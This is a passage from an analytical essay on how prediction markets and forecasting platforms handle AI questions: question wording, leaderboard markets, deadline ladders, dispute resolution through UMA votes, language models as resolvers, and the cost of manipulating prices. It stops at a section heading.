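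Differences in wording could explain a small part of this gap or all of it. Metaculus users expect the two definitions of general AI to be met about three years apart. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, concludes that differences between published AGI dates come almost entirely from people confusing different levels of ability. It cites an expert survey in which rewording the question moved the median forecast by about seventy years.

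Forecasts on identically worded questions give that conclusion some support. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, only three years before the experts. On Manifold's copy of the stronger Metaculus question, 23 traders put the expected date at 2036, about six years after Metaculus' median. Some of that difference arises because Manifold displays an average, which a few very late dates can make later.

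But these comparisons don't show how LEAP's panel would answer Metaculus' question, which is the comparison that matters. The two groups differ in more than their definitions, and LEAP's experts have been too cautious on several benchmarks with clear wording. For wording alone to explain the gap, AI would have to pass Metaculus' four tests more than two decades before it could outperform most professionals at desk work. That is possible, given how quickly the older tests became outdated, but two decades seems long. Wording probably explains a large share of the gap, and the choice of forecasters much of the rest.

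### What a "best AI model" price measures

Polymarket's monthly markets on which company has the best AI model are among the easiest AI questions to settle. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the rules for October 2025. Polymarket would check the text ranking on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month, and the company whose model had the highest score would win.

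The rules required "style control" to be off. This setting adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, because visitors tend to vote for long, neatly laid out answers. Arena turns it on by default, so anyone who opened the website would have seen a different table from the one that decided the market. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* shows a parallel market that used the default setting. It had $924,000 of trading, compared with $4.7 million for the October market without style control. Google won both, but the two settings could easily produce different winners.

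If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically won. Suppose the table showed only whole numbers, and xAI's model scored 1,501.4 and Google's 1,500.6. Both would appear as 1,501, and Google would win despite having the lower score.

Polymarket's rules for a "third-best AI model" market in February 2026 still used scores, but a market that opened at the end of April used ranks. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* describes the newer rules, which order by rank, then by unrounded score, and alphabetically only if both are equal. Under these rules, xAI would win in the example above.

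The switch to ranks makes little difference to which model takes first place. Arena has given models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate statistically, so the model with the highest score is always among those ranked first, and the tie-break then selects it. Ranks matter much more in *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, where a tie for first place is enough for a Yes, so several companies can win.

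A high price in these markets shows that traders are confident about who will lead, not that the leader is much better. In the spring of 2026, by the same page's account, the top four American labs were within roughly 25 points of each other. On the scale Arena uses, the chance that voters prefer the model with a 25-point lead is

1 / (1 + 10^(−25/400)) ≈ 54%.

A contract could trade at 95% even though voters would choose the leading model's answer over the fourth lab's only slightly more than half the time.

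The price measures commercial competition over the next few weeks, including who is about to launch something, provided nobody has rigged the votes. It doesn't measure how fast AI is improving. If every lab's model became twice as useful next month, the ranking could stay the same and no contract's price would change. It also doesn't cover unreleased models, or work that visitors to a chatbot website rarely judge, such as a week-long software project. The price is useful to an investor, but a benchmark forecast is more useful to a policymaker who wants to know how capable AI will be.

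Trading volume can be misleading too. In October 2025 the most heavily traded contract was on Microsoft. It drew $1.1 million in trades, compared with $417,000 for Google's, but ended at zero. Some of the Microsoft trading probably came from people earning a small, nearly safe return by betting against a company with no chance.

Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* recorded the 29 July prices for the end-of-2026 market. Google was at 12%, OpenAI at 9%, xAI at 3% and DeepSeek at 2%. "Company B", a placeholder for a possible new competitor, was at 50% because nobody had traded it.

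### Separating whether from when

Many AI questions take the form "Will this company release its next model by 31 March?" A low price can mean that traders doubt the release will happen at all, or that they expect it in April. Exchanges can separate these possibilities with a deadline ladder, which lists the same question with several deadlines. The ladder below is a made-up example.

| Contract | Price | Chance of release by then, if it comes by 31 December |
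|---|---|---|
| By 31 January | 15% | 20% |
| By 31 March | 45% | 60% |
| By 31 December | 75% | 100% |

The December price shows how likely traders think a release is this year. Dividing an earlier month's price by the December price gives the chance that the model arrives by the end of that month if it arrives this year. With a March price of 45% and a December price of 75%, the chance for March is 60%. If the March price then dropped to 30% while the December price stayed at 75%, a headline saying that the chance of a release had fallen to 30% would be misleading, because traders would only have come to expect the release later.

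Real ladders can have an even wider spread. In late February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, Polymarket traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by the day it happened and a 75% chance of one by the end of the year. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, compared prices on 338 ladders about geopolitical conflicts with simple reference forecasts. About seven eighths of the information the prices added concerned whether an event would happen. The other eighth concerned when it would happen, and the margin of error on that part included zero.

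Prices also responded late to surprises. One day before the first report of an event, the main contract stood at 50% or more for only 56% of the geopolitical events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions that the researchers checked. For the 42 events where the ladder showed when traders expected the event, that date was typically 18 days too late.

Fan and colleagues didn't study AI, but a model launch on an announced date is presumably more like a central-bank meeting, and a launch that only the company's staff know about is more like a military strike. When only staff know about a launch, a high price is better evidence that the model is coming than that it is coming this week.

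A reader who wants a figure for this week can estimate one from the ladder. If the 31 January contract above has 30 days left and a release is equally likely on each day (assuming it hasn't happened yet), the chance of a release within seven days is 1 − 0.85^(7/30), or about 4%. In the conflict data, when estimates made this way reached 50%, the event followed within a week 44.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for single contracts. But the ladder gave warning of fewer events, 18.8% compared with 43.5% for single contracts.

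Questions with deadlines also make a platform look better at spotting change than it is. About 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets have resolved No, so someone who always answered No would be right about that often without foreseeing anything. Metaculus' date questions don't require a series of questions with different deadlines, because each forecaster gives a whole range of dates at once.

### Who writes the questions, and what do they leave out?

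The amount of checking varies a great deal between platforms, as does the range of subjects.

| Platform | Checks before a question opens | Neglected AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | None required | Few, but many markets have little trading or vague rules |
| Polymarket and Kalshi | Staff write or approve the rules | Social effects, safety, and most events more than a year or two away |
| Metaculus | Moderators select and edit | Few, but questions on AI's consequences attract few forecasters |
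| LEAP | Researchers draft, sometimes from panellists' suggestions | Week-to-week news and competition between labs |

Vague questions on Manifold can attract many traders. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had 268, although its outcome depended on what unnamed "industry experts" agreed. One trader refused to bet for that reason. The creator of another question, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account, so moderators had to choose a definition of AGI after people had already bet. They considered requiring an AI that could take over a remote worker's job or one that could pass an extreme Turing test. Many traders had apparently bet No on the assumption that passing a Turing test wouldn't be enough.

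Professional staff make similar mistakes. In April 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether a particular Claude model would be "the top-ranked AI model" at the end of the month, without saying whose ranking it meant. Kalshi's staff probably had Arena in mind, but several other rankings also fit the published rule. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded the market from its trading experiment because of this ambiguity.

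LEAP's researchers have more time. In *Introducing LEAP*, a staff member explains that they have, for example, asked panellists to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question they could resolve in the next survey. This helps them avoid measuring only what is already on a leaderboard. It doesn't guarantee good questions, and one critic complained that even the slowest of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 assumed very rapid progress.

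Commercial exchanges mostly list what people will bet on repeatedly. Mahrous sorted 802,863 Polymarket contracts into broad subjects. Cryptocurrency and finance made up 45.4% and sport 28%, while AI was too small to have its own category. One template, on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over 15 minutes, accounted for 343,098 contracts.

Metaculus has the opposite problem, with plenty of important questions but too few people answering them. In July 2026 it listed eleven questions about the world five years after AGI, on topics such as employment, inequality, poverty and human survival. The median question had 35 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question of when AGI will arrive. Only 28 people had forecast the share of Americans who would have jobs. More people had forecast the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, than had answered all eleven questions.

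LEAP gives these subjects more attention. Its 2026 surveys have covered robots, the economy, security, health and happiness. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%. LEAP also asks about things that have no obvious measure. About 68% of its experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. That effect may matter more than any benchmark score, but it would be very hard for an exchange to settle a question about it.

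The most serious gap for policymakers is probably the shortage of conditional questions, such as whether a licensing law for powerful AI would reduce the chance of a disaster. Alexander says these questions are scarce because refunding everyone when the condition isn't met is inconvenient, and because they attract fewer customers than sports betting.

Even a well-traded conditional market might not show whether a policy would help. A government might pass a licensing law because a disaster already looked likely, and the market would then forecast more disasters with the law than without it, even if the law helped. AI forecasters could in principle work through many combinations of circumstances to separate cause from correlation, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on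 *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect.

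## Who decides the outcome of a question, and how are disputes settled?

Most questions have obvious outcomes, so it hardly matters who announces them. On Polymarket, people challenge only about 1% of proposed answers. When an outcome is unclear, the decision usually falls to the question's author on Manifold, the exchange's staff on Kalshi, holders of a cryptocurrency on Polymarket, and administrators on Metaculus. Who decides matters for AI forecasts because many AI questions depend on ambiguous words like "released", "best" and "solved".

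### Decisions by authors, staff and administrators

Manifold's system is quick and cheap, but it relies on the judgement of one person, the question's creator. The creator of *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a collection of yes-or-no questions, promises to settle anything ambiguous using "my best judgement". One question was whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would remain free to use. The creator thought it was still free, then realised they had been looking at a paid account and ruled No. A trader argued for cancelling the question, since a model that wasn't free when the year began couldn't "remain" free. The creator kept the No because GPT-4o had been free until August 2025.

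The same creator decided in May 2026 that a stock-market listing by SpaceX would count as one by xAI, because the two companies had merged. Both rulings seem reasonable, but people who had bet earlier could not have known how the creator would rule.

Kalshi's staff check each outcome against the source named in the contract's rules, which the exchange files with its federal regulator. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases, according to Kota (2026), *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Kalshi has no direct stake in the answer, because the losing traders' money pays the winners. But traders have to trust one company to interpret rules it wrote itself, and some are vague. For example, the April 2026 contract on the "top-ranked AI model" didn't name a ranking.

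On Metaculus, forecasters can argue for an outcome in the comments, but an administrator decides. The administrator marks a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question turns out to be flawed. Neither kind affects anyone's score. This is fairer to forecasters than a doubtful ruling, but it leaves some of the hardest cases out of Metaculus' accuracy figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of annulled AI questions.

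### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket's staff write the rules, but they normally leave the ruling to UMA, the outside oracle. UMA treats an answer as correct unless somebody objects. Suppose a market asks whether OpenAI will release a new frontier model by 9 December. According to Polymarket, the process then works as follows:

1. Someone proposes the answer Yes and puts up a bond, typically $750.
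2. For two hours, anyone can object by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, Yes becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. If somebody objects, a second round begins, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
4. If somebody objects again, people spend 24 to 48 hours presenting evidence on UMA's Discord server. Holders of UMA's token then vote for about 48 hours, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes.
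5. If the vote supports the proposer, they get their bond back plus half the challenger's bond. Proposers who were wrong, or who proposed too early, lose their whole bond. Voters on the losing side pay a penalty too.

An undisputed market takes about two hours to settle after the first proposal, and one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. (Polymarket settles its markets on short-term cryptocurrency prices automatically, from a data feed.)

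Originally anyone could make a proposal. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage, and the following month UMA introduced a list of approved proposers. To qualify, a blockchain address needed at least 20 proposals in the previous three months and an accuracy above 95%. Only 37 qualified, but they had already made 96% of all proposals. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports that they were 99.7% accurate, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Beginners made many of the wrong proposals, sometimes encouraged by people who wanted to profit by challenging them.

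UMA soon relaxed the requirement to five proposals in six months but still required 95% accuracy, and by November 2025 the list had 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. With only two months compared, easier questions could explain some of the drop, but it is so large that most of it is probably real.

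According to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, most Polymarket markets accept proposed outcomes only from approved addresses, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose one. Risk Labs, which develops UMA, manages the list of approved addresses and can change it at its discretion. Anyone can still object to a proposed outcome.

A newer version, which the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited in July 2026, gives trusted operators more control. UMA's team opens each request for an answer, and only an approved account can finalise the result. After the first objection, the software opens a replacement round. UMA's voters still rule on the original round, but Polymarket ignores their decision and uses the replacement round's result. The software sets no limit on how long a question can stay unresolved. If a request gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can record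 the result directly.

Administrators also had these powers under the older contracts but hardly ever used them. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions through November 2025 and found 17 pauses or flags and ten other administrative actions.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

The best-known contested vote was on a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April 2025. In late March, UMA's voters ruled Yes, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Traders had bet about $7 million. According to news reports, a single token holder cast roughly a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its clarification of the rules but refused to give refunds.

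UMA penalizes whoever votes with the minority, even if the minority is right, which helps explain how voters could reach an answer that many of them doubted. Suppose a voter is 90% sure that the correct answer is No but thinks there is a 60% chance that most votes will go to Yes. Voting No carries a 60% risk of a penalty and voting Yes a 40% risk, so the voter is safer voting for the answer they think is wrong.

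Usually this does no harm, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Rahman and colleagues argue that it can go wrong when large holders visibly back a false answer early, citing the minerals market as an example. UMA hides votes until the poll closes, but people can still announce how they plan to vote. Critics told DL News that voters try to predict the majority's answer instead of saying what they believe.

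An answer needs 65% of the votes to pass. If a holder with 25% of the votes chooses Yes, then Yes needs 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points (about 53% of everyone else's votes), while No needs 65 (about 87%). That holder can make one answer much easier to reach than the other, but can't decide the outcome alone.

The large holder may not have changed this result. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had said in early March that Ukraine was ready to sign, and the question in the title was whether Ukraine would agree, so an honest voter could have chosen Yes. Outsiders can't easily distinguish an honest reading of unclear rules from a self-interested one, which is part of the problem with a vote like this.

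### How common are disputes, and who votes on them?

Estimates of how often people dispute a proposal range from about 1% to 1.5%. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or 1.0%. UMA estimated about 1.3% in August 2025, and Kota gives 1.5%. Only 253 of the disputes in Nechepurenko's data came after an earlier dispute or other reset, so most disputed questions never needed a deciding vote.

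The number of votes has grown quickly since then. According to Market Briefs, 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, compared with 79 six months earlier. But Polymarket has also been listing many more questions, so the share that people dispute may not have risen much. On its newest contracts, the number of proposals doubled between September and November 2025.

A few addresses make most of the proposals. In September 2025, the first month in which UMA enforced the approved list, one address made 66% of proposals on the managed system. In November, the busiest address made 45%. Nechepurenko also found that the first proposal matched the final result more than 99.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the final result, so the match would be 100% if everyone stopped checking.

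The system's accuracy therefore depends on people noticing a mistake within two hours. Disputers are more varied than proposers. In November, 39 addresses raised the 64 disputes on the managed system, and none raised more than eight.

Voting power is concentrated too. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass an answer by themselves. In May 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* found that the ten largest wallets had cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The newspaper linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, The Defiant (2026) reports. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

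Barron's (2026) found such conflicts far more often. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets that UMA's voters had settled over four months, some voters had active bets, and all of those voters supported the outcome that would pay them. The difference between 36 in 50 and one in five is too large to be chance, so the two newspapers probably linked wallets in different ways or counted different sets of disputes. Dow Jones, which owns both, has a data partnership with Polymarket, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

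A voter whose vote matches their bet may still be honest, since someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is No would probably bet on No and then vote for it. To show that conflicts changed results, researchers would have to find disputes where removing the interested votes reverses the ruling. Neither investigation seems to have reported that. The conflict is still a serious weakness. UMA's voters are anonymous, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, so traders can't ask those with a stake to step aside. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit, filed in 2026, alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

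### Rules that run out

The largest disputes have been about the meaning of ordinary words. In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Zelensky would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters eventually ruled that this wasn't a suit. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because people disagreed about whether an interim agreement was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

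Sometimes none of a question's available answers fits the outcome. Two players shared the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship title, but Polymarket's system could mark only one as the winner, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

Polymarket can clarify a question's rules after trading starts, as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total. A clarification can decide a market's outcome. In 2026, traders disputed an $85 million market about whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." UMA's voters then upheld a ruling of No. One trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* complained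 that the note had left the voters no choice.

Voters went against Polymarket's clarification in the minerals case but followed the one in the Strategy case, so a trader can't be sure how much weight a clarification will carry. If an AI company reached a benchmark score in December but published it in January, a question about reaching that score by the end of the year would resolve No under a rule similar to the one applied in the Strategy case.

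### Disputes over AI questions

Nobody seems to have published a dispute rate for AI questions alone. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, sorted 558 disputed Polymarket events by subject, and the largest groups were sport, politics and cryptocurrency. The sizes of these groups mostly reflect what people bet on. The individual AI cases show what people argue about, but not how often AI questions are disputed.

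After the creator of Manifold's "Will we get AGI before 2026?" deleted their account, a moderator proposed settling it with a demanding Turing test. Several traders objected that such a test wouldn't show whether an AI could "learn quickly, and learn from experience", as the question required. One thought that even an AI able to do a remote worker's job might not meet the original description.

The moderator disclosed that they had bet heavily on No and said this biased them towards stricter criteria. One trader asked for moderators without bets to take over and suggested that cancelling the question might be wiser. Another opposed cancellation because it could take back profits people had made years earlier.

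In spring 2025, with the price at 5%, they still hadn't agreed on a definition of AGI. The moderator and at least one critic agreed that AI hadn't reached AGI yet, so the vagueness probably did little harm to a question with a 2025 deadline. But the creator had written matching questions with deadlines into the 2040s, and traders wanted the same definition for all of them. The later questions will be much harder to settle, now that people such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang say AGI is already here.

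Polymarket tries to prevent arguments about model releases by ruling on likely borderline cases in advance. In its December 2025 market on OpenAI's next frontier model, GPT-5.2 would count as a successor to GPT-5.1, according to rules reproduced by Polymarket Explorer. A new model in OpenAI's separate o-series would also count, but a version specialised for programming or a cheaper "mini" version wouldn't. For Claude 5, Polymarket required a launch open to the public and excluded closed trials.

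Rules that define "release" are useful because AI companies often give selected customers access before the public. METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026, yet in June people were still betting on its release date, and one of those contracts drew $1.2 million. Without a definition, traders could reasonably have disagreed about the date by a month or more.

Leaderboard markets have clear rules for breaking ties but weaker ones for when the leaderboard is unavailable. If Arena's website is down when Polymarket needs to check it, the market stays open until the site returns. If Arena closes permanently, Polymarket will use "another resolution source". The rules for a June 2026 market on Polymarket Explorer don't name that source, and other rankings might well put a different model first.

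In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on different evidence. The Olympiad's coordinators had graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had asked former medallists to grade its answers. A question about whether any AI would reach the gold standard had a clear answer whether or not OpenAI's grading counted. A question about whether OpenAI would reach it depended on who had to do the grading, and a question about whether an AI would literally win a medal might have resolved No.

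Questions about solved problems have the same weakness. LEAP counts a Millennium Prize problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which takes at least two years. Manifold's 2026 collection includes a question on whether "an open millennium prize problem is solved, involving some AI assistance", and its creator decides the outcome. The same proof could count in 2026 on Manifold and not until 2028 or later on LEAP. Neither rule is wrong, but comparing the two forecasts without reading the rules would be misleading.

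Better wording would prevent some of these disputes, but perhaps fewer than expected. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model told them apart only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from unexpected events and conflicting evidence. However, the models may have been poor at spotting vague rules, and the researchers didn't analyze AI questions separately.

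### How an expected dispute changes the price

Traders are paid according to the ruling, so the price reflects the chance of a Yes ruling, which can differ from the chance that the event happens. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* makes this criticism of Polymarket, but it applies to any market that relies on someone's judgement to settle questions.

Suppose an AI company is 90% likely to release a model this month, but it may do so in a way that leaves room for argument. Traders think that if the release happens, there is an 88% chance of a Yes ruling. If it doesn't happen, there is still an 8% chance of a Yes ruling, perhaps because voters mistake a limited trial for a release. Ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money, the contract is worth

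0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.80.

The market would show 80%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that traders saw a 20% chance of no release. Half of that doubt is about the ruling, but the price doesn't show this, because a trader who thought the event was 80% likely and trusted the ruling completely would pay the same.

Unreliable rulings can also make unlikely events look more likely. With the same two error rates, an event with a 5% chance would trade at

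0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.12.

The price would be more than double the true probability. For questions about unlikely AI events, most of the price could come from the chance that the question is wrongly resolved Yes.

The price also depends on how borderline cases are resolved. Suppose everyone agrees that by a certain date there is a 10% chance of an AI system that clearly counts as AGI, a 30% chance of one that might count, and a 60% chance of nothing close. The right price for a contract that pays $1 on "yes" is then about 10 cents if the borderline case resolves "no" and 40 cents if it resolves "yes".

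| If the system might or might not count | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| The question resolves No | 10% |
| The question is annulled and everyone gets their money back | 14% |
| Each side gets half, as Polymarket's system allows | 25% |
| The question resolves Yes | 40% |

The figure is 14% because traders get a refund in the borderline case, so that case doesn't affect their profit. Only the 10% chance of a clear Yes and the 60% chance of a clear No matter, and 10 divided by 70 is about 14%. The same reasoning applies on Metaculus, where an annulled question doesn't affect anyone's score. Four platforms could therefore publish quite different numbers even if their forecasters agreed about AI.

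The distortion is tiny for most markets. If people dispute 1% of proposals and voters get a quarter of those wrong, about one ruling in 400 is mistaken. The risk is concentrated in questions with vague terms. Traders who have read the rules can often spot it in advance, and so can readers who check the comments, where people usually raise such problems long before the deadline.

Prices can also stay below $1 after an event has clearly happened. Nechepurenko lists several possible reasons, including unclear rules, fees, outdated offers and the cost of locking up money until the market settles. A price of 97 cents the day after a model launch doesn't necessarily mean traders see a 3% chance that the launch won't count.

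### Can language models do the judging?

Language models are cheap and fast, and they needn't have bets on the questions they decide, so they are an obvious alternative to anonymous voters. Tests so far suggest that they get most rulings right but make too many mistakes to decide every question alone.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had already settled. They let the models search the web but told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times per market and took the majority answer.

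| Model | Agreement with UMA's ruling |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o with search preview | 71.4% |

The top three models are too close to separate with 259 markets. The scores also measure agreement with UMA, whose voters can be wrong. If they made a mistake, as many traders believe they did on Ukraine's minerals, a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. The best models' true error rate on disputed questions could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

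Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chainlink, an oracle company, in which language models answered 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy. They were right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. An overall error rate of about 11% would be far worse than Polymarket's current system, in which 99% of proposals draw no objection.

Kota tested whether several models could correct each other's mistakes, using 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. Three inexpensive models received the same search results. The best model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When Kota had them debate, accuracy fell to about 76%, apparently because models abandoned correct answers in response to confident wrong ones.

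Kota proposes a better approach, in which models settle only the easy questions and people settle the rest. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. This implies that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. For comparison, always answering No would have been right on 59% of all the questions.

AI questions would probably need human judges more often than most. Kota's models were right on more than 92% of questions about sport and finance but less than 67% of those about companies, the category closest to many AI markets. Only ten questions concerned science and technology. Stronger models would presumably do better, but using them to judge AI questions would create a new conflict of interest. If Claude or GPT were the judge, an AI company's own product would sometimes decide whether that company had released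 a model on time or taken first place.

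## How easily can someone push the displayed probability?

On a quiet market, someone can shift the displayed probability by five points for a dollar or two, and much of the shift can last for months. Busy markets cost far more to move, and other traders have good reason to move them back. Someone who wants to mislead readers can also fake trades without moving the price, which makes the probability look better supported than it is, or tamper with the source that settles the question. Tampering is probably the greatest danger for contracts on which AI model is best, because so many of them depend on one website where anyone can vote.

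### What does it cost to move a price?

The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known formula for an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It applies the log score to trading. Someone who raises the price from p to r makes a profit of b × ln(r/p) if the event happens. If it doesn't, they lose everything they paid, which is

b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The market's sponsor sets the liquidity by choosing b, and doubling b doubles the cost of any given price change. With b = 100, moving the price from 20% to 50% costs 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 units. For that, the manipulator gets about 139 Yes contracts, each of which pays one unit if the event happens. If the right probability was 20%, those contracts are worth 27.7 units on average, so the manipulator can expect to lose 19.3 units.

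Manifold uses a different formula, which it calls Maniswap. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, explain that for a market that opens at 50%, the program keeps the number of Yes contracts in its pool multiplied by the number of No contracts constant. Suppose the pool holds 200 Yes and 50 No, which makes the price of Yes 50/250, or 20%. A player pays 50 mana, and the program turns it into 50 Yes and 50 No. It then hands the player 150 Yes, which leaves 100 of each. The product is still 10,000, and the price is now 50%. (For markets that open at other prices, Maniswap weights the two sides unequally.)

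| Push | Logarithmic rule, b = 100: cost | Expected loss | Manifold's formula, product of 10,000: cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 47.0 | 19.3 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 1% to 5% | 4.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| 95% to 99% | 160.9 | 4.1 | 559.1 | 15.7 |

The expected losses assume that the starting price was right. Under both formulas, someone can cheaply make an unlikely event look five times as likely. This is a problem for questions about AI disasters, where the difference between 1% and 5% matters a great deal.

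An order book has no such formula, so the cost depends on other people's offers. Suppose traders are offering 500 Yes contracts at 22 cents, 500 at 30 cents and 500 at 40 cents, and the next offer is at 51 cents. A manipulator can buy all 1,500 for $460 and then offer to buy more at 49 cents, and the site will show a midpoint of 50%. If the event has a 20% chance, the contracts are worth $300, so the expected loss is $160. Anyone who knows the true chance can then sell to the manipulator at 49 cents. Each contract sold this way costs the manipulator another 29 cents on average, so holding the price up can cost much more than raising it.

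A median, by contrast, responds to the number of forecasters rather than to money. Suppose a hundred honest people have answered a question and someone adds ten false accounts, all forecasting 99%. The median moves from between the 50th and 51st honest forecasts to between the 55th and 56th. A shift of five ranks usually changes the result by only a few percentage points, however extreme the false forecasts are.

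Metaculus' default figure is much easier to push than a plain median, because it gives recent forecasts more weight. If ten false accounts submit the newest of 110 forecasts, they carry about 42% of the weight. They would raise the result to about the 86th-lowest of the 100 honest forecasts, if honest people's views don't depend on when they answered. The false accounts' share falls to about 25% once ten honest people have updated, but that could take weeks on a question with little activity. An outsider can't do this to LEAP's panel, because its organisers choose who answers.

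### The 817-market experiment

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long a push lasts by betting on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They chose 817 yes-or-no markets, many of them about AI, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In one group they bet Yes until the price rose five points, in another they bet No until it fell five points, and in the third they placed no bets. Every market had at least ten traders. They excluded markets where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 mana (then $2).

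The bets opened a gap of about ten points between the average prices of the raised and lowered markets. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

| Time since the bets | Gap in average price | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to eight points. Most of the correction came in the first week, and some markets corrected much faster than others.

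| Characteristic of the market | Share undone in a week, with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Metaculus difference is nearly as large, but it comes from only about 76 markets. It still makes sense, because traders who can look up another forecast have less reason to treat Manifold's price as evidence.

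Rasooly and Rozzi's model of the market helps explain why traders didn't fully correct the prices. In a simulation with 11 traders who held different views, the traders reversed only about 40% of a push from 50% to 55%. Traders don't like to risk too much on one question, so those who already thought the price was too high bought only a few more No contracts. If traders also revise their beliefs towards the price, they undo less of the push, and if they trust the price completely, they undo none of it. Revising towards the price can be reasonable, since a sudden rise might mean that somebody knows something they don't.

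These pushes probably did little harm to accuracy. After 60 days, each group's average price was about 2.8 points from where it would otherwise have been. If the original price was right, an error of that size adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score. The error would matter more to someone reading a single forecast, particularly if the true chance was 3% and the site showed 6%.

Real money doesn't seem to have protected prices from manipulation. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 of Manifold's real-money sweepcash markets. Moving a price by four points cost them $15.72 on average and never more than $175. Among markets with recent trading, prices recovered by 43%, compared with 51% in the play-money experiment. The real-money sample was small, so this doesn't show that cash makes recovery slower.

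Both experiments used small markets, and their results may not carry over to a contract with millions of dollars of trading. An earlier field test in racetrack betting found that the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, but the experimenter had cancelled the bets after about 12. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push in a very large market might last longer than theirs did, because undoing it would cost more. They also think a real manipulator could do better by betting repeatedly. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

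### Do manipulators attract their own opponents?

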